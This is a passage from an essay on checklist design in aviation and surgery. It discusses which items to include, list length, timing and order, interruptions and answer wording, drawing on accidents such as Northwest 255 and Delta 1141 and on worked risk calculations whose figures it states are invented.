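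Gawande reports that Boorman defines killer items as the steps that are most dangerous to skip and that people still sometimes overlook. Weiser and colleagues used a similar rule for the surgical checklist, aiming to include steps that would be deadly if missed and high-risk steps that surgical teams were known to overlook repeatedly.

A designer can choose these items better than a pilot in a hurry. The pilot checks whatever comes to mind, which is probably what he is least likely to have forgotten. The other pilot may have different items in mind, so neither can tell what the other has left out. A designer can compare accident reports and simulator trials beforehand and give every crew the same list.

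The designer's main problem is a lack of data. According to Gawande, people in aviation want to know which steps are most critical and how often pilots miss them, but the figures are not always available. The WHO group had even less information, because medicine rarely publicises such errors and its simulators are less advanced. The group therefore relied on surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and other specialists to agree on estimates of where errors occur.

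### A selection test

The definitions suggest judging each item by three factors: how much harm skipping it would do, how likely the crew is to skip it, and how likely it is that nothing else will catch the omission in time. Multiplying them gives the risk that the item is meant to reduce. The omission and warning failure rates in the examples below are invented.

Suppose that a crew forgets to set the flaps for takeoff on one flight in 1,000. The pilots are unlikely to notice, because the aircraft taxis normally with the flaps up and they usually can't see anything outside the cockpit that would alert them. The takeoff warning is then the only safeguard left. If it fails one time in 100, one flight in 100,000 without a checklist would attempt to take off with the flaps up and no warning. That aircraft would probably crash, so the flaps belong on even the shortest list.

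Checking the flaps is less urgent before landing, because pilots can tell from the aircraft's speed, attitude and rate of descent that something is wrong. Degani and Wiener searched NASA's voluntary reports from 1983 to 1989 and found no case of a crew landing without extending the flaps. Such landings may have gone unreported, but the search supports the idea that pilots usually notice.

Suppose a pilot forgets the shoulder harness on one flight in 1,000 and nobody notices. The omission matters only if the flight also has an accident, which according to Gawande happens on one flight in 500,000. Both would happen on one flight in 500 million, and the probable harm would be an injury to one pilot. Even if pilots forgot the harness on one flight in ten, the figure would be one in 5 million. The harness is therefore a poor candidate for a short list.

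Cockpit window heating takes ten minutes to become operational. Loukopoulos and colleagues note that if the crew discovers during taxi that it is off, they may have to delay the flight. The heating is not a killer item in this situation, but it could qualify for the checklist under Boeing's rule because a delay has an adverse impact on normal operation. An airline that lists it to avoid delays must have the crew check it well before taxi.

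| Item | Harm without a checklist | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Flaps before takeoff | 1 flight in 100,000 | Loss of the aircraft |
| Shoulder harness | 1 flight in 500 million | Injury to a pilot |
| Window heat | 1 flight in 1,000 | Delay of up to ten minutes |

A designer can leave out even a vital step if crews almost never forget it. Boeing's checklist for an unlatched cargo door in flight has only seven lines. It omits informing air traffic control, briefing the flight attendants and finding the nearest safe airport. Boorman told Gawande that the omissions were intentional, because professional pilots almost never fail to take these steps when needed.

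The test ranks the items, but a designer still has to decide where to stop. Each new item makes the list longer, and the crew may then check the other items less carefully. Let *R* be the combined risk of the items already on the list, *m* the share of wrong settings that the crew overlooks, and *d* the amount by which a new item raises that share. An item with risk *r* is worth adding if

*r*(1 − *m* − *d*) > *Rd*.

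The left side is the risk that checking the new item removes, and the right side is the risk that the crew adds by checking the other items less well.

For example, suppose a list has ten items of equal risk and the crew overlooks 10 per cent of wrong settings. If adding an eleventh item raises that share to 10.5 per cent, the new item must carry at least one-eighteenth of the risk of an existing item to be worth adding. If the share rises to 12 per cent, the new item must carry nearly a quarter of that risk. If the addition doesn't affect how carefully the crew checks the rest, any item with some risk is worth adding, and the airlines with long lists are right. The dispute therefore depends largely on *d*, for which there is no good measurement.

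### Five to nine items, 60 to 90 seconds

Advice about checklist length often includes a limit of five to nine items, which Gawande calls "a rule of thumb some use" in his account of his conversation with Boorman. Gawande says this is the limit of working memory, the small store in which people hold information while using it. Boorman did not think designers had to follow the rule strictly, because a crew may have 20 seconds in one situation and several minutes in another.

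Time also limits how long a checklist should be. Boorman said that after about 60 to 90 seconds at a pause point, a checklist often becomes a distraction from other things. People start to take shortcuts and miss steps.

Working memory is a weak reason to limit the number of items on a checklist. The argument comes from the psychologist George Miller, who proposed in 1956 that people can normally hold seven items in mind, plus or minus two. A pilot reading a checklist from a card has to remember only the current item and the place on the list. Degani and Wiener instead use Miller's finding to recommend dividing a long list into groups, such as hydraulic items and electrical items, with a visible gap between them so that pilots can keep their place. This does not limit the total number of items. Weiser and colleagues cite Miller's paper for their advice that a checklist should ideally fit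 on one page, which has even less to do with working memory.

More practical experience supports the time limit. Boeing staff spent hours watching pilots try early versions of its checklists in simulators, timing them and cutting items. Gawande estimates that the three 777 lists before taxi took about 30 seconds each, or 5 to 7.5 seconds per item. At that pace, a limit of 60 to 90 seconds allows 8 to 18 items, so it is looser than the limit of five to nine items. The 81 items on the DC-9 would take about seven to ten minutes, spread over several lists.

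The WHO group aimed for a checklist that teams could complete in 60 to 90 seconds in most situations. In a study of the checklist at eight hospitals, compliance with standards of care improved by 65 per cent and the death rate after surgery fell by nearly half. The study tested the checklist as a whole, so it does not show whether a longer version would have worked worse.

There is some evidence that long lists cause problems. Many pilots complained that they accidentally skipped items on them, and Swain and Guttman, whose nuclear plant estimates appeared earlier, thought people might be more likely to overlook any given item on a longer list. Gawande tried an early surgical checklist in his own operating room, found it too long, and gave up by the end of the day. But that list was also unclear. Nothing on it told the nurse to read the items aloud, so she ticked all the boxes by herself.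 It is therefore hard to know how much of the failure was due to length.

Cirimele, Wu and colleagues write in *RapidRead* that nobody had empirically validated guidelines such as "fewer than 10 items per pause point" for medical checklists. They instead measured how quickly medical staff could find information on a checklist for a cardiac emergency. Eleven doctors and two emergency medical technicians each answered 15 questions with each of five designs. The average answer took 8.1 seconds with a design that divided the information into coloured blocks, and 5.7 seconds with one that drew on the same content but showed details only for the current step.

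The experiment suggests that people find information faster when there is less on the screen. But the participants were looking up answers to questions, and the researchers did not vary the number of items or count skipped steps. A direct test of length would give crews short or long versions of a list in a simulator, with a few controls secretly set wrong, and count how many of the wrong settings each crew found. The results would also let designers estimate *d*.

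### The case against very short lists

An airline cannot easily show that a very short list works, because nearly every flight ends safely whichever list the crew uses. Degani and Wiener add that such a list is even harder to defend after an accident. Investigators can identify a missing item that might have prevented the crash, but they cannot identify the accidents that were avoided because a shorter list kept crews attentive. An airline could better defend its list if it had recorded why it left out each item.

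Those reasons can also stop being true. In the engine-start incident described in the previous section, maintenance workers had left the start levers in the idle position. The airline's full checklist, which the crew had run when they first took over the aircraft that day, included these levers, but the shorter list for intermediate stops did not. Leaving them out is normally sensible, because the levers should still be where the crew left them. But the chance of a wrong setting rises sharply after someone else has worked in the cockpit. Degani and Wiener expect the captain to consider this and decide whether to run the full list again. The same problem could affect the shortened checklists that Pope describes.

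A short list is also easier to memorize, which makes it tempting not to use the card. Of the six 757 crews that Degani observed, two did not perform the flight-phase checklists on one leg of their trip. The card stayed in its slot from taxi to landing, and neither first officer commented. Degani and Wiener thought the airline's very short 757 list had made it tempting to rely on memory.

But other factors may have contributed. In both cases the captain was the pilot not flying, and the leg was a short one after a long one, the last of the day. Six crews are also too few for a reliable estimate. If they were a random sample, the true share of crews who skipped the lists could be anywhere from about 4 to 78 per cent. The habit also extended beyond the 757. On a Boeing 727, a flight engineer ran the checklists from memory for an entire trip, with the card stuck in a crack at the edge of his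 panel.

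## Where the check is placed and in what order it runs

A good pause point has a trigger the crew will recognise and a named person who calls for the list. It comes when little other work is going on and there is enough time to fix a mistake before the next stage.

Airlines usually specify who calls for the list but often let the pilots decide when. Degani and Wiener found that many pilots use events inside or outside the cockpit as personal cues. They remember the BEFORE START list when the passenger doors close, TAXI when they get permission to taxi, BEFORE TAKEOFF when they reach the line where aircraft wait before the runway, and DESCENT at 18,000 feet. But some flights lack the usual cue, and a busy pilot may not notice it when it comes. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Approach-and-landing Accident Reduction Tool Kit* (2000) adds that a tailwind or a malfunction can change the pace of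 an approach, so the cue comes at an unexpected time.

Whoever calls for the list also has to judge whether the other pilot is free to run it. In one report to NASA, a flight engineer was struggling to get the final loading figures when the captain began the takeoff. The crew finished the BEFORE TAKEOFF list 10 knots below the speed above which it is normally too late to stop on the runway. The person who filed the report thought a 30-second wait would have been enough.

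Pressure to leave on time can remove the pause altogether. Degani and Wiener cite the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing more than 180 people. In a memo, an operations manager had told staff to pressure the first officer if he was not moving fast enough.

### Tight and loose coupling

Degani and Wiener use the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of coupling to explain why some moments are bad for running a checklist. In a loosely coupled system, such as a post office, one step can wait without spoiling the next. In a tightly coupled system, such as a chemical plant, the next step follows almost immediately, leaving little time to recover from a mistake. A checklist is loosely coupled in principle, because the crew can stop after any item, but it becomes tightly coupled when they have to run it during a task that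 can't wait.

Taxiing is one such task, especially near a runway. In another report, both pilots were busy with a checklist while the captain taxied towards what he thought was a parallel taxiway. He saw an aircraft to his right beginning its takeoff and stopped just short of the runway, moments before it passed in front of him. Degani and Wiener therefore recommend finishing the TAXI list as close to the gate and as far from active runways as possible. Captains usually call for it once they are clear of obstacles and know their route, when an interruption is least likely.

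An airline's rules can prevent a crew from running a checklist while they have time for it. One crew shut down an engine to save fuel while waiting in a long line for takeoff. Their airline did not allow them to run the TAXI list, which included the flaps, on one engine. They called for the BEFORE TAKEOFF list as they rolled onto the runway, with another aircraft about to land. When the captain advanced the power, an automated voice warned that the flaps and slats were not set. The captain had previously worked for an airline that the current one had bought. That airline had used a separate list for taxiing on one engine, which included the flaps.

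The landing list can create a similar problem. One airline did not let crews call it complete until the flaps had reached their final landing position. On some flights this happened as low as 500 feet above the height at which the pilots must decide whether to land. This worked reasonably well when a flight engineer helped with the list, but poorly with only two pilots. In one case, the crew were lowering the gear and flaps and answering the list when they should have been switching to the tower's radio frequency. They discovered after landing that they were on the wrong frequency and had never heard their landing clearance.

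Another airline lets crews call the landing checklist complete at the first stage of flap extension, even if they still have to extend the flaps further. They can then put the card away and concentrate on the approach. The checklist then doesn't cover the final flap setting, but pilots are much more likely to notice a wrong setting during the approach than before takeoff.

### Early checks, late checks and repeated items

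In 1969, after the 1968 Pan American crash, the NTSB recommended a reminder of every critical item "immediately prior to takeoff". A check at that point covers the aircraft as it will fly, including any changes the crew made while taxiing. A flap setting that was correct at the gate may be wrong at the runway, because the right setting depends on the aircraft's weight and the runway's length. The controller may assign another runway, or the crew may agree to start partway along the planned one to avoid a queue.

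Degani and Wiener object to late checks because a crew near the runway is also listening to the tower, watching for landing aircraft and preparing for takeoff. They recommend checking critical items earlier and repeating only one or two that may change, such as the flaps and the trim. Delta 1141 supports their concern, since the flaps item came near the end of its TAXI list and the crew reached it just as they had to hurry.

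The NTSB's wording allows an early check in addition to the late one, and Degani and Wiener want both. The two recommendations differ over how many items the crew should cover just before takeoff.

A simple calculation shows what this depends on. Let *e* be the chance that the crew sets an item wrongly before the early check, and *k* the chance that they introduce an error afterwards because the required setting has changed. Let *m* be the share of wrong settings that the early check misses, and *n* the share that the late check misses. The approximate chance of taking off with a wrong setting is:

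- with an early check only, *em* + *k*
- with a late check only, (*e* + *k*)*n*
- with both checks, (*em* + *k*)*n*

Suppose the crew makes the original error on one flight in 1,000 and, when the setting changes, gets the new one wrong one time in 100. Suppose also that an early check misses 5 per cent of wrong settings, a rushed late check misses 30 per cent, and the two checks fail independently. These figures are invented.

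| How often the required setting changes | Early check only | Late check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 1 in 66,667 |
| One flight in 50 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 2,778 | 1 in 13,333 |
| One flight in 10 | 1 in 952 | 1 in 1,667 | 1 in 3,175 |

With these figures, a single check should come early if the setting changes on fewer than about one flight in 28, and late otherwise. Adding a late check to the early one prevents 3.5 wrong settings per 100,000 flights if the setting never changes, but 73.5 if it changes on one flight in ten. Because each repeated check takes time at a busy moment, this supports repeating only the few items that may change.

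The placement of an item also depends on how long a mistake takes to correct. A crew waiting at the runway can extend the flaps in seconds, but they would have to return to the gate for fuel, so they should check the fuel before they leave. They can also check it too early. At one airline in Denver, the preflight list included the fuel, although in about 75 per cent of departures the fuel was not yet on board when the crew finished the list. One crew put the item off, forgot it, and discovered about ten minutes after takeoff that nobody had fuelled the aircraft, so they had to fly back to Denver. An item should come after the work it checks is normally finished and before a mistake becomes too difficult to correct.

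### Northwest 255

Northwest Flight 255 shows what can happen when the trigger for a checklist fails. Northwest required the captain to call for every checklist on the ground and the first officer to ask about any abnormal delay. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) describes how both safeguards failed on 16 August 1987.

The crew completed the BEFORE START list, started the engines and received permission to taxi at about 8.35 pm. First officers could extend the flaps once the aircraft had cleared the parking ramp, without waiting for the captain to call for the TAXI list. The crew had planned for one of two other runways, but the controller sent them to runway 3 Center, the shortest of the three. The first officer listened to a new recording of the weather and airport information, then looked up whether the aircraft was light enough for the shorter runway. Meanwhile, the captain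 missed a turn and the controller gave them a new route.

Other Northwest pilots testified that they usually finished the TAXI list within a minute or two of starting to move. Degani and Wiener quote the NTSB's explanation that the aircraft was no longer where pilots normally began the list by the time this crew had dealt with the interruptions. The captain never called for the list and the first officer never asked about it. Takeoff speeds and trim were both on the list. Someone mentioned the speeds and the captain mentioned the trim, but no one replied to either remark.

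The runway change may also have delayed the flaps directly. The NTSB suggested that the first officer might have waited because he expected to need a different setting, but it could not establish why he didn't extend them. Dean and Pruchnicki (2008), two airline safety specialists, write that he "obviously" decided to delay the flaps, but the evidence doesn't support that certainty.

The crew had time to correct the mistake. The aircraft stood on the runway with its parking brake set for nearly a minute before takeoff. According to the NTSB, the flaps needed about six seconds to retract from 11 degrees, so extending them should not have taken much longer. But nothing prompted the crew to check the flaps. The takeoff warning had no electrical power, for reasons investigators could not determine. The aircraft struck a light pole and crashed just beyond the airport, killing 154 of the 155 people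 on board and two on the ground.

The flaps item had moved from the BEFORE TAKEOFF list to the TAXI list before the crash. The crew flew under the procedures of Republic Airlines, which Northwest had bought the year before. Republic's crews used to taxi with the flaps at 15 degrees, and the BEFORE TAKEOFF list included an item for selecting the takeoff setting. In May 1985 Republic told crews to select the takeoff setting as soon as they began taxiing, and added the flaps item to the TAXI list. It kept the item on both lists during the transition, then removed it from BEFORE TAKEOFF in December 1986, eight months before the crash.

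Removing the flap item from the BEFORE TAKEOFF list may have mattered. The first officer of Flight 255 went through the list's four items, although the captain had not called for it and the NTSB found that he did only three of them properly. If the flap item had still been on the list, he would have had another reason to check the flaps. He might have answered without looking, but the accident is still a good argument for repeating the item.

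Dean and Pruchnicki compare the crash with an incident in January 2008, in which the captain of a CRJ200 regional jet did call for the TAXI list. He then realised he was turning the wrong way and interrupted the first officer to ask the controller about the route. The crew never returned to the list. Near the runway they ran another checklist, which ended with a message that should appear on the screen only if the aircraft is ready for takeoff. The message was not there, but the first officer announced it and later said he thought he had seen it. The flap warning sounded when he advanced the power, and the captain stopped the aircraft at about 30 knots.

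Boeing has since automated the trigger for the BEFORE TAKEOFF checklist on the 787. Barshi (2021), in *Insight*, reports that some crews of the earlier 777 rolled onto the runway without flaps because an interruption had stopped them from calling up that list. Their screens sometimes still showed the AFTER START list. On the 787, the BEFORE TAKEOFF list appears automatically when satellite navigation places the aircraft near the start of its planned runway. An earlier interruption can't stop the list from appearing, but the crew still has to run it properly.

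### The order of the items

The order of items has to follow how the aircraft works. For example, pilots can't usefully check hydraulic pressure before turning on the pumps. Degani and Wiener also recommend following the layout of the panels, preferably from top to bottom, in the same order as the flow. The crew can then move steadily across the cockpit, and their position on the panel helps them find their place after an interruption.

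The advice is to put the most critical items first because the further the crew gets down the list, the more likely it is to have been interrupted. If each item carries a 2 per cent chance of an interruption, the crew has a 98 per cent chance of finishing the first item without one, a 77 per cent chance of finishing the first 13, and a 22 per cent chance of finishing all 76 items on the longest list in the previous section.

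These principles sometimes conflict. The most critical item may involve a control at the bottom of a panel or depend on someone outside the cockpit. Even then, Degani and Wiener think critical items should usually come first. The flaps were already first on Northwest 255's TAXI list, but this could not help because the crew never started the list.

The Air New Orleans crash three months earlier involved a critical item that came last on the aircraft's BEFORE TAKEOFF list, moving the levers that control engine speed to 100 per cent. The captain had flown the type, a BAe Jetstream 31, for only 47 hours, and the first officer for 15. Both had much more experience on the Beechcraft 99, in which pilots set the equivalent levers before taxiing. According to Degani and Wiener, the NTSB concluded that the crew, hurrying because of the controller, may have reverted to this habit and believed the levers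 were already set.

The crash suggests that the end of the last list before takeoff is a bad place for a step essential to safe flight. Moving the item might not have saved the aircraft, because the pilots' habit and inexperience also contributed, as did the division of work. The captain said he had moved the levers himself, although the airline assigned that task to the other pilot. The airline had also revised the normal checklist seven times between January and May 1987, which the NTSB thought might have confused crews.

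Moving the item earlier on the checklist would have given the crew more time after checking it, but they would still have had to set the levers just before takeoff. Setting them earlier, as Beechcraft 99 pilots did, would leave more time to notice an omission, if the aircraft can taxi safely with the levers set.

### Interruptions

Pilots using a paper card have to remember where they stopped. According to Barshi, they may resume a line or two past the correct place, or remember doing an item on an earlier flight and think they have just done it. A pilot who flies several times a day has many nearly identical memories to confuse.

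Some airlines require a crew that stops partway through a checklist to call "hold" and name the item where they stopped. The Flight Safety Foundation recommends that they also call "resume" when they return, and repeat the last item they completed. This takes a few seconds and helps both pilots remember the same place. But most of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said they very rarely made the hold call, and Linde and Goguen found the same in a 1987 study of Boeing 707 simulator sessions.

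Pilots also use their own reminders. Many keep a thumb beside the current item, but the lines are often too close together for this to be precise, and holding it there through a long interruption keeps that hand from other tasks. Some write the item on a pad. Several 737 pilots at one airline extended the cockpit's retractable compass when they were waiting for fuel, because seeing it out of place reminded them that something was unfinished.

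Dean and Pruchnicki recommend restarting the entire list after an interruption. One US airline already required this, but Degani and Wiener thought it reasonable only for short lists. If each item carried a 2 per cent chance of interruption, a crew that restarted every time would read an average of 15 items to finish a 13-item list, but 182 to finish a 76-item list. Barshi sees the value of restarting but notes that crews don't always have time and often feel sure they remember their place.

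A checklist can also interrupt other work. In a 1979 study for NASA, Monan examined 169 airline reports about distractions and classified 22 as caused by checklists. In all 22, the crew had given the checklist priority over air traffic control. A pause point should therefore be placed where the checklist and the work of taxiing or flying won't interrupt each other.

The crew of a Republic DC-9-82 nearly lost their aircraft in 1983 after starting the CLIMB checklist earlier than usual. The pilot not flying read and answered this list alone, and it included switching on the pumps for the centre fuel tank. During takeoff, a knob came off the autopilot panel and distracted both pilots, and the captain called for the list during a turn. The first officer, who was new to the aircraft, thought the captain wanted to keep the flaps and slats extended. He decided to run the list only as far as the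 hydraulic pumps, then wait for the order to retract the flaps and slats.

That order came while he was still working through the first part. He retracted the flaps and slats, changed radio frequency and continued with the list. He later wrote that he might have left the centre-tank pumps off. Both engines used up the fuel in the wing tanks and stopped at 35,000 feet over Utah, although the centre tank held enough to finish the flight. During the emergency descent, the crew switched on all the fuel pumps. The engines restarted at 12,200 feet, and the crew landed safely at Las Vegas.

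The distraction, the early call and the first officer's uncertainty all contributed to the omission, so the incident can't show that any one of them alone caused it. A fixed trigger, such as the retraction of the flaps and slats, would at least have let him go through the whole list without planning a stop in the middle. A second pilot checking the pump switches could also have caught the omission.

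### The three stops in surgery

The designers of the WHO surgical checklist placed its three pause points before the patient receives the anaesthetic, before the surgeon makes the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Lifebox's *Checking In On The Checklist* puts the total at 19 prompts, or about six for each pause.

Weiser and colleagues describe the pause points as natural breaks in the work, when the team could confirm simple but important steps and carry out any they had missed.

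| The team stops before | Examples of what they check | Why a later check would be worse |
|---|---|---|
| The anaesthetic | Allergies, a difficult airway, the risk of heavy bleeding | The patient may need help breathing before the team has the right equipment ready |
| The first cut | The patient's name, the operation, the site, antibiotics | The surgeon may already have cut in the wrong place |
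| Leaving the operating room | Counts of needles, sponges and instruments, labels on tissue samples | The team may have to bring the patient back to remove a missing item |

A team can finish a check more easily before surgery than during taxiing, because the surgeon can normally delay the first cut until the check is done, whereas an aircraft keeps moving towards the runway unless the captain stops it. An emergency operation may allow less time.

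A problem can still be easier to fix at one pause point than at another. If the team discovers before the first cut that the patient hasn't received antibiotics, they can give them, but the drug needs time to reach the tissue. A missing sponge is still fairly easy to deal with in the operating room, although the surgeon may have to reopen the wound.

The surgical checklist left more of the method to the team than a cockpit checklist usually does. Team members had to confirm aloud that each step was complete before moving to the next stage, but they could decide how and in what order to carry out the steps. The checklist also had to include a briefing about the operation, because surgical teams, unlike flight crews, did not routinely hold one.

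The WHO group tried each draft with one team before testing it more widely. These trials exposed unexpected timing problems and unclear wording. Weiser and colleagues do not describe comparing these three stopping points with others, so their support for them comes from the trials and from reasoning about when a team can still fix a problem. They encouraged hospitals to adapt the checklist to their own workflow, but advised against removing a safety step unless another procedure ensured that someone would do it.

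## How items are worded, answered and marked as done

A crew can reach the right item at the right moment and still miss a wrong setting, because the pilot may answer without looking. The wording of the answer affects how likely this is. Degani and Wiener found that many of the checklists they examined used "set", "checked" or "completed" as answers. They recommend that pilots state the actual position or value whenever possible.

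They quote a pilot's report to NASA about a late-night departure. The first officer normally entered a takeoff speed on the autopilot panel during taxi. Tired and rushed, he left the old landing speed there, and a marker on the airspeed indicator was also still set to a landing speed. At the checklist item for airspeed and engine pressure ratio (a measure of thrust), the crew looked at the markers and thought they were in their normal places. The pilot answered "checked and set". The crew noticed the mistake only during the takeoff roll.

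That pilot wanted the airline to replace "checked" with answers such as "altimeters 30.10". The number is the air pressure, in inches of mercury, that pilots set on the altimeter so that it shows the correct height. He pointed out that the number takes no longer to say, while "checked" is easy to say without checking anything.

A pilot can answer "set" without knowing the flap position, because the word fits every position. To answer with a number, he has to get it from somewhere, most obviously the indicator. The other pilot can also compare a number with the plan. If the crew planned flaps 5 and the answer is "flaps 1", the other pilot may notice the difference, which "flaps set" would have hidden. Degani and Wiener add that saying the takeoff or landing speeds aloud helps the crew prepare mentally for what comes next.

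| Item | Weak answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Altimeters | "Checked" | "30.10" |
| Airspeed and engine pressure ratio | "Checked and set" | "125, 2.00" |
| Fuel | "We are OK" | The quantity, such as "19,000 pounds" |
| Flaps | "Set" | The position, such as "15" |

One reasonable exception is the overhead panel on many modern aircraft, where every light is off when the crew has configured the aircraft correctly. AIN accepts the single item "overhead panel" and the answer "set" here, provided each pilot verifies that no lights are on.

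A value answer can also be accurate when the setting is wrong. In another report to NASA, a crew taking off near the maximum weight on a hot day had worked out that they needed flaps 5 instead of their usual flaps 1. Both pilots acknowledged the change, then set the flaps and speeds for flaps 1 from habit. On the checklist they answered "flaps 1", which was true. Halfway down the takeoff run, one of them realised the mistake and moved the lever to 5. The answer therefore helps only if someone compares it with the value the flight requires.

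Degani and Wiener are not quite consistent about which value the pilot should state. In their discussion they ask for the item's "actual status", but in the guideline at the end of their study they ask for its "desired status". The difference matters because a card can print only the desired value, and a pilot can repeat a printed value without looking up from the card. The card can't supply the correct value if it changes from flight to flight. They support the rule with pilots' reports and reasoning, and cite no experiment comparing answers that state a value with the answer "set".

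### Delta 1141 and the expected answer

As Delta Flight 1141, a Boeing 727, taxied out at Dallas-Fort Worth in 1988, the flight engineer read "flaps" from the checklist and the first officer answered with values, "fifteen, fifteen, green light", although the flaps were still up. According to AIN, this was a normal response. The two numbers should come from the position indicators for the inboard and outboard flaps, and the green light shows that the devices on the front edge of the wing are extended. With everything retracted, the indicators would have shown zero and the light would have been off.

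The NTSB measured less than a second between the challenge and the answer on the cockpit voice recorder. That left the first officer little time to do what a proper answer required.

The recording can't show whether he looked. He may have recited the usual answer, or glanced at the indicators and seen what he expected. Either way, a pilot who gives the same numbers on most flights can learn to say them by rote, just like the word "set". Answering with a value therefore protects best when the value varies, although a pilot may still recite the planned figure from memory.

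A pilot can also look straight at a wrong setting and not notice it. Degani and Wiener explain that perception combines what the eyes see with what is already in memory. A pilot who checks the same panel many times builds up a mental model of how it should look. The model speeds up the work and frees attention, but it can override what is in front of the pilot. Many of the pilots they interviewed said they had at some time looked at an item in the wrong position, perceived it as correct and answered accordingly. For example, a pilot may see the flap lever at 5 and call "flaps 5" when it is at zero, because it has always been at 5 at that point in the list.

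One such mistake broke a tow bar. Someone had left open a valve that connected an airliner's two hydraulic systems, but the flight engineer answered during the checklist that it was closed. Before pushback, the captain told the ground crew that the valve was closed and that one of the systems had no pressure. In fact, pressure was reaching the nose-wheel steering, and the bar broke as the tractor pushed the aircraft back. The only explanation offered by the person who reported the incident was that a crew who look at the same switch and gauge before every departure may come to expect "closed" and "zero". The two people who checked the valve probably shared that expectation.

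Repetition also makes pilots more likely to answer without checking the aircraft. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) describes how, with practice, the sense of having finished one checklist item prompts the next with very little thought. Pilots told Degani and Wiener that the list often became a "sing-song" answered from memory. Hurrying makes this worse, since laboratory research shows that people make more errors when they respond faster. Dismukes and Berman later observed 60 ordinary flights and counted 43 answers given without looking, which suggests that the habit persisted.

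Some pilots know they do this and try to compensate. Some give all the answers first, then look over the controls to check them. Others run a private check from memory just before takeoff. Degani and Wiener saw this as a sign that the pilots sensed the official check was poor. The private check still depends on memory, and it works only if there is time left and nothing interrupts it.

Airlines can require two people to check an item. In March 1994, a Continental MD-82 ran off the end of a runway at LaGuardia after the crew abandoned the takeoff. The NTSB named the crew's failure to run the prestart checklist properly as one of the direct causes. It also criticised the airline for not requiring both pilots to confirm and answer configuration items, such as the flaps, during taxi and before takeoff, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Studies Suggest Methods for Optimizing Checklist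 Design and Crew Performance* (1995). The tow-bar incident shows that this remedy has limits, but a second pilot who looks before hearing the answer has at least some chance of seeing something different.

### Touching the control

Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots touch the controls, switches and displays as they go through the list. A pilot who reaches for a control tends to look at it, and the other pilot can see which control is meant.

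*Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications* (Segal, 1994) gives an example from a pilot's report. To shut down engine 2, the captain put his hand on the control that stops the engine and turns its propeller edge-on to the air. He named the control aloud, and the other pilot looked down, saw that the captain's hand was on the correct one, and called "pull". They continued through the emergency checklist in the same way. But while the second pilot was watching the captain's hand, the aircraft passed the intended airport, and the crew landed at the wrong one.

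Pilots should also touch a control in a way that leaves its indicator visible. In another report that Segal quotes, a pilot had to lift his first officer's hand off the display to read the radio frequency the first officer had selected.

Touching can become as automatic as speaking. For example, Degani and Wiener saw pilots touch the checklist card above the instrument panel but leave it in its slot and run the list from memory.

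### Names, familiar words and the last item

Aircraft manufacturers use different names for the same control. The switch for starting an engine may be called a master switch, master lever, start lever or engine switch. The levers that control engine power may be called throttles, thrust levers or power levers. A pilot who moves to another type of aircraft has to learn new names as well as a new cockpit. Degani and Wiener recommend that an airline use one name for each control across its fleet, and they describe one airline that had revised its checklists and manuals to do this.

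Other rules come from research on speech. Designers should use a small vocabulary of common words that are easy to tell apart by sound, in a predictable order. The Flight Safety Foundation also recommends numbering the steps, using as few words as possible, and abbreviating consistently. Designers also have to keep the checklist consistent with the aircraft's manual. Turner and Huntley found one case in which the two prescribed opposite actions.

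Predictable wording makes a phrase easier to hear in a noisy cockpit, but it also leads people to hear what they expect. In one report, a ground controller told a crew to taxi "short of taxiway Lima", meaning they should stop before it. The crew, distracted by checklists and background noise, thought they should taxi "via" Lima. Crews therefore still need to look at the control itself, even when the wording is standard.

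Pilots do not always use the standard words. Degani and Wiener heard crews start a list with "let's do it" and saw them answer with a thumbs-up. Some pilots found the official wording clumsy, while others wanted to sound original or show their experience, for example by calling the fuel "gasoline". Pilots who had flown together for a while expected each other to understand. But improvised wording can make the other pilot lose his place or mistake an answer for ordinary conversation. A captain who jokes through the checklist also suggests to a junior pilot that the checklist doesn't matter.

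The last item should be a written completion call, such as "BEFORE START checklist complete", because a paper card doesn't itself show that the crew has finished. Some airlines required the call but did not print it, and a few ignored it altogether. Where it wasn't printed, Degani and Wiener often found that pilots left it out or mumbled it. The only signal was then the card being put back in its slot, which a pilot busy flying could easily miss.

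A crew in Chicago had not finished the BEFORE START list when a mechanic called for pushback. They went ahead and started the engines. The mechanic then had trouble disconnecting the tow bar and asked whether one of the hydraulic systems was under pressure. The pilot who filed the report realised only then that the list was unfinished. The mechanic was not hurt. Since then, the pilot has kept the card on top of the radar screen until the list is complete, so that its unusual position reminds him.

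The completion call tells both pilots that they can turn to other work, but it cannot show that an item was skipped. The pilot makes the call after reaching the bottom of the card, whether or not the crew has answered every item.

### Print and layout

According to AIN, the main advice from Degani's 1992 typography report and later guidance is to use a plain typeface without serifs (the small strokes at the ends of letters) and lower case for most of the text. Lower-case words have distinctive outlines because some letters rise above the line and others drop below it, whereas a word in capitals looks like a rectangle.

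The UK Civil Aviation Authority's CAP 676 and the FAA's Order 8900.1 both recommend 12-point type for the body of a checklist (minimum 10) and 14-point type for headings (minimum 12). Both prefer black print on white, and the UK guidance also accepts black on yellow. AIN's general recommendation is larger, at 14 to 20 points. Size matters more for older pilots, because at about 50 the retina receives half as much light as it does at 20.

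Researchers have tested some of this advice on readers, but AIN cites no experiment in which a different typeface or type size reduced checklist errors in a cockpit. The Air New Orleans crash provides only weak evidence. The type on the airline's card was 57 per cent smaller than recommended, and investigators listed this as a contributing factor, but the captain said he had moved the engine-speed levers, so it is unclear how much larger print would have helped. The closest thing to a layout trial is the comparison of medical checklists by Cirimele, Wu and colleagues, described earlier, but it measured how fast people found information, not how many items they skipped.

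### Keeping track of finished items

A paper card looks the same before and after the crew has done an item. Swain and Guttman estimated that nuclear plant staff make about one error in 100 items without ticking them off, and three in 1,000 when they do. These expert estimates give a rough idea of how many errors ticking might prevent, although they come from another industry.

The difference would add up over a long list. If the errors are independent, a crew would make at least one on a 13-item card about 12 per cent of the time without ticks and 4 per cent with them. On a 76-item card, the figures would be 53 and 20 per cent. Most of these errors would do no harm on a do-confirm list, because the setting would usually be correct anyway. The ticks help only if pilots make each one immediately after completing the item.

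Ticking a card with a grease pencil is awkward in a cockpit, especially at night, so manufacturers developed other devices. Degani and Wiener describe several:

- The scroll checklist used on military transports. Pilots liked it, but it is small and hard for the rest of the crew to read, and it keeps no record of skipped items.
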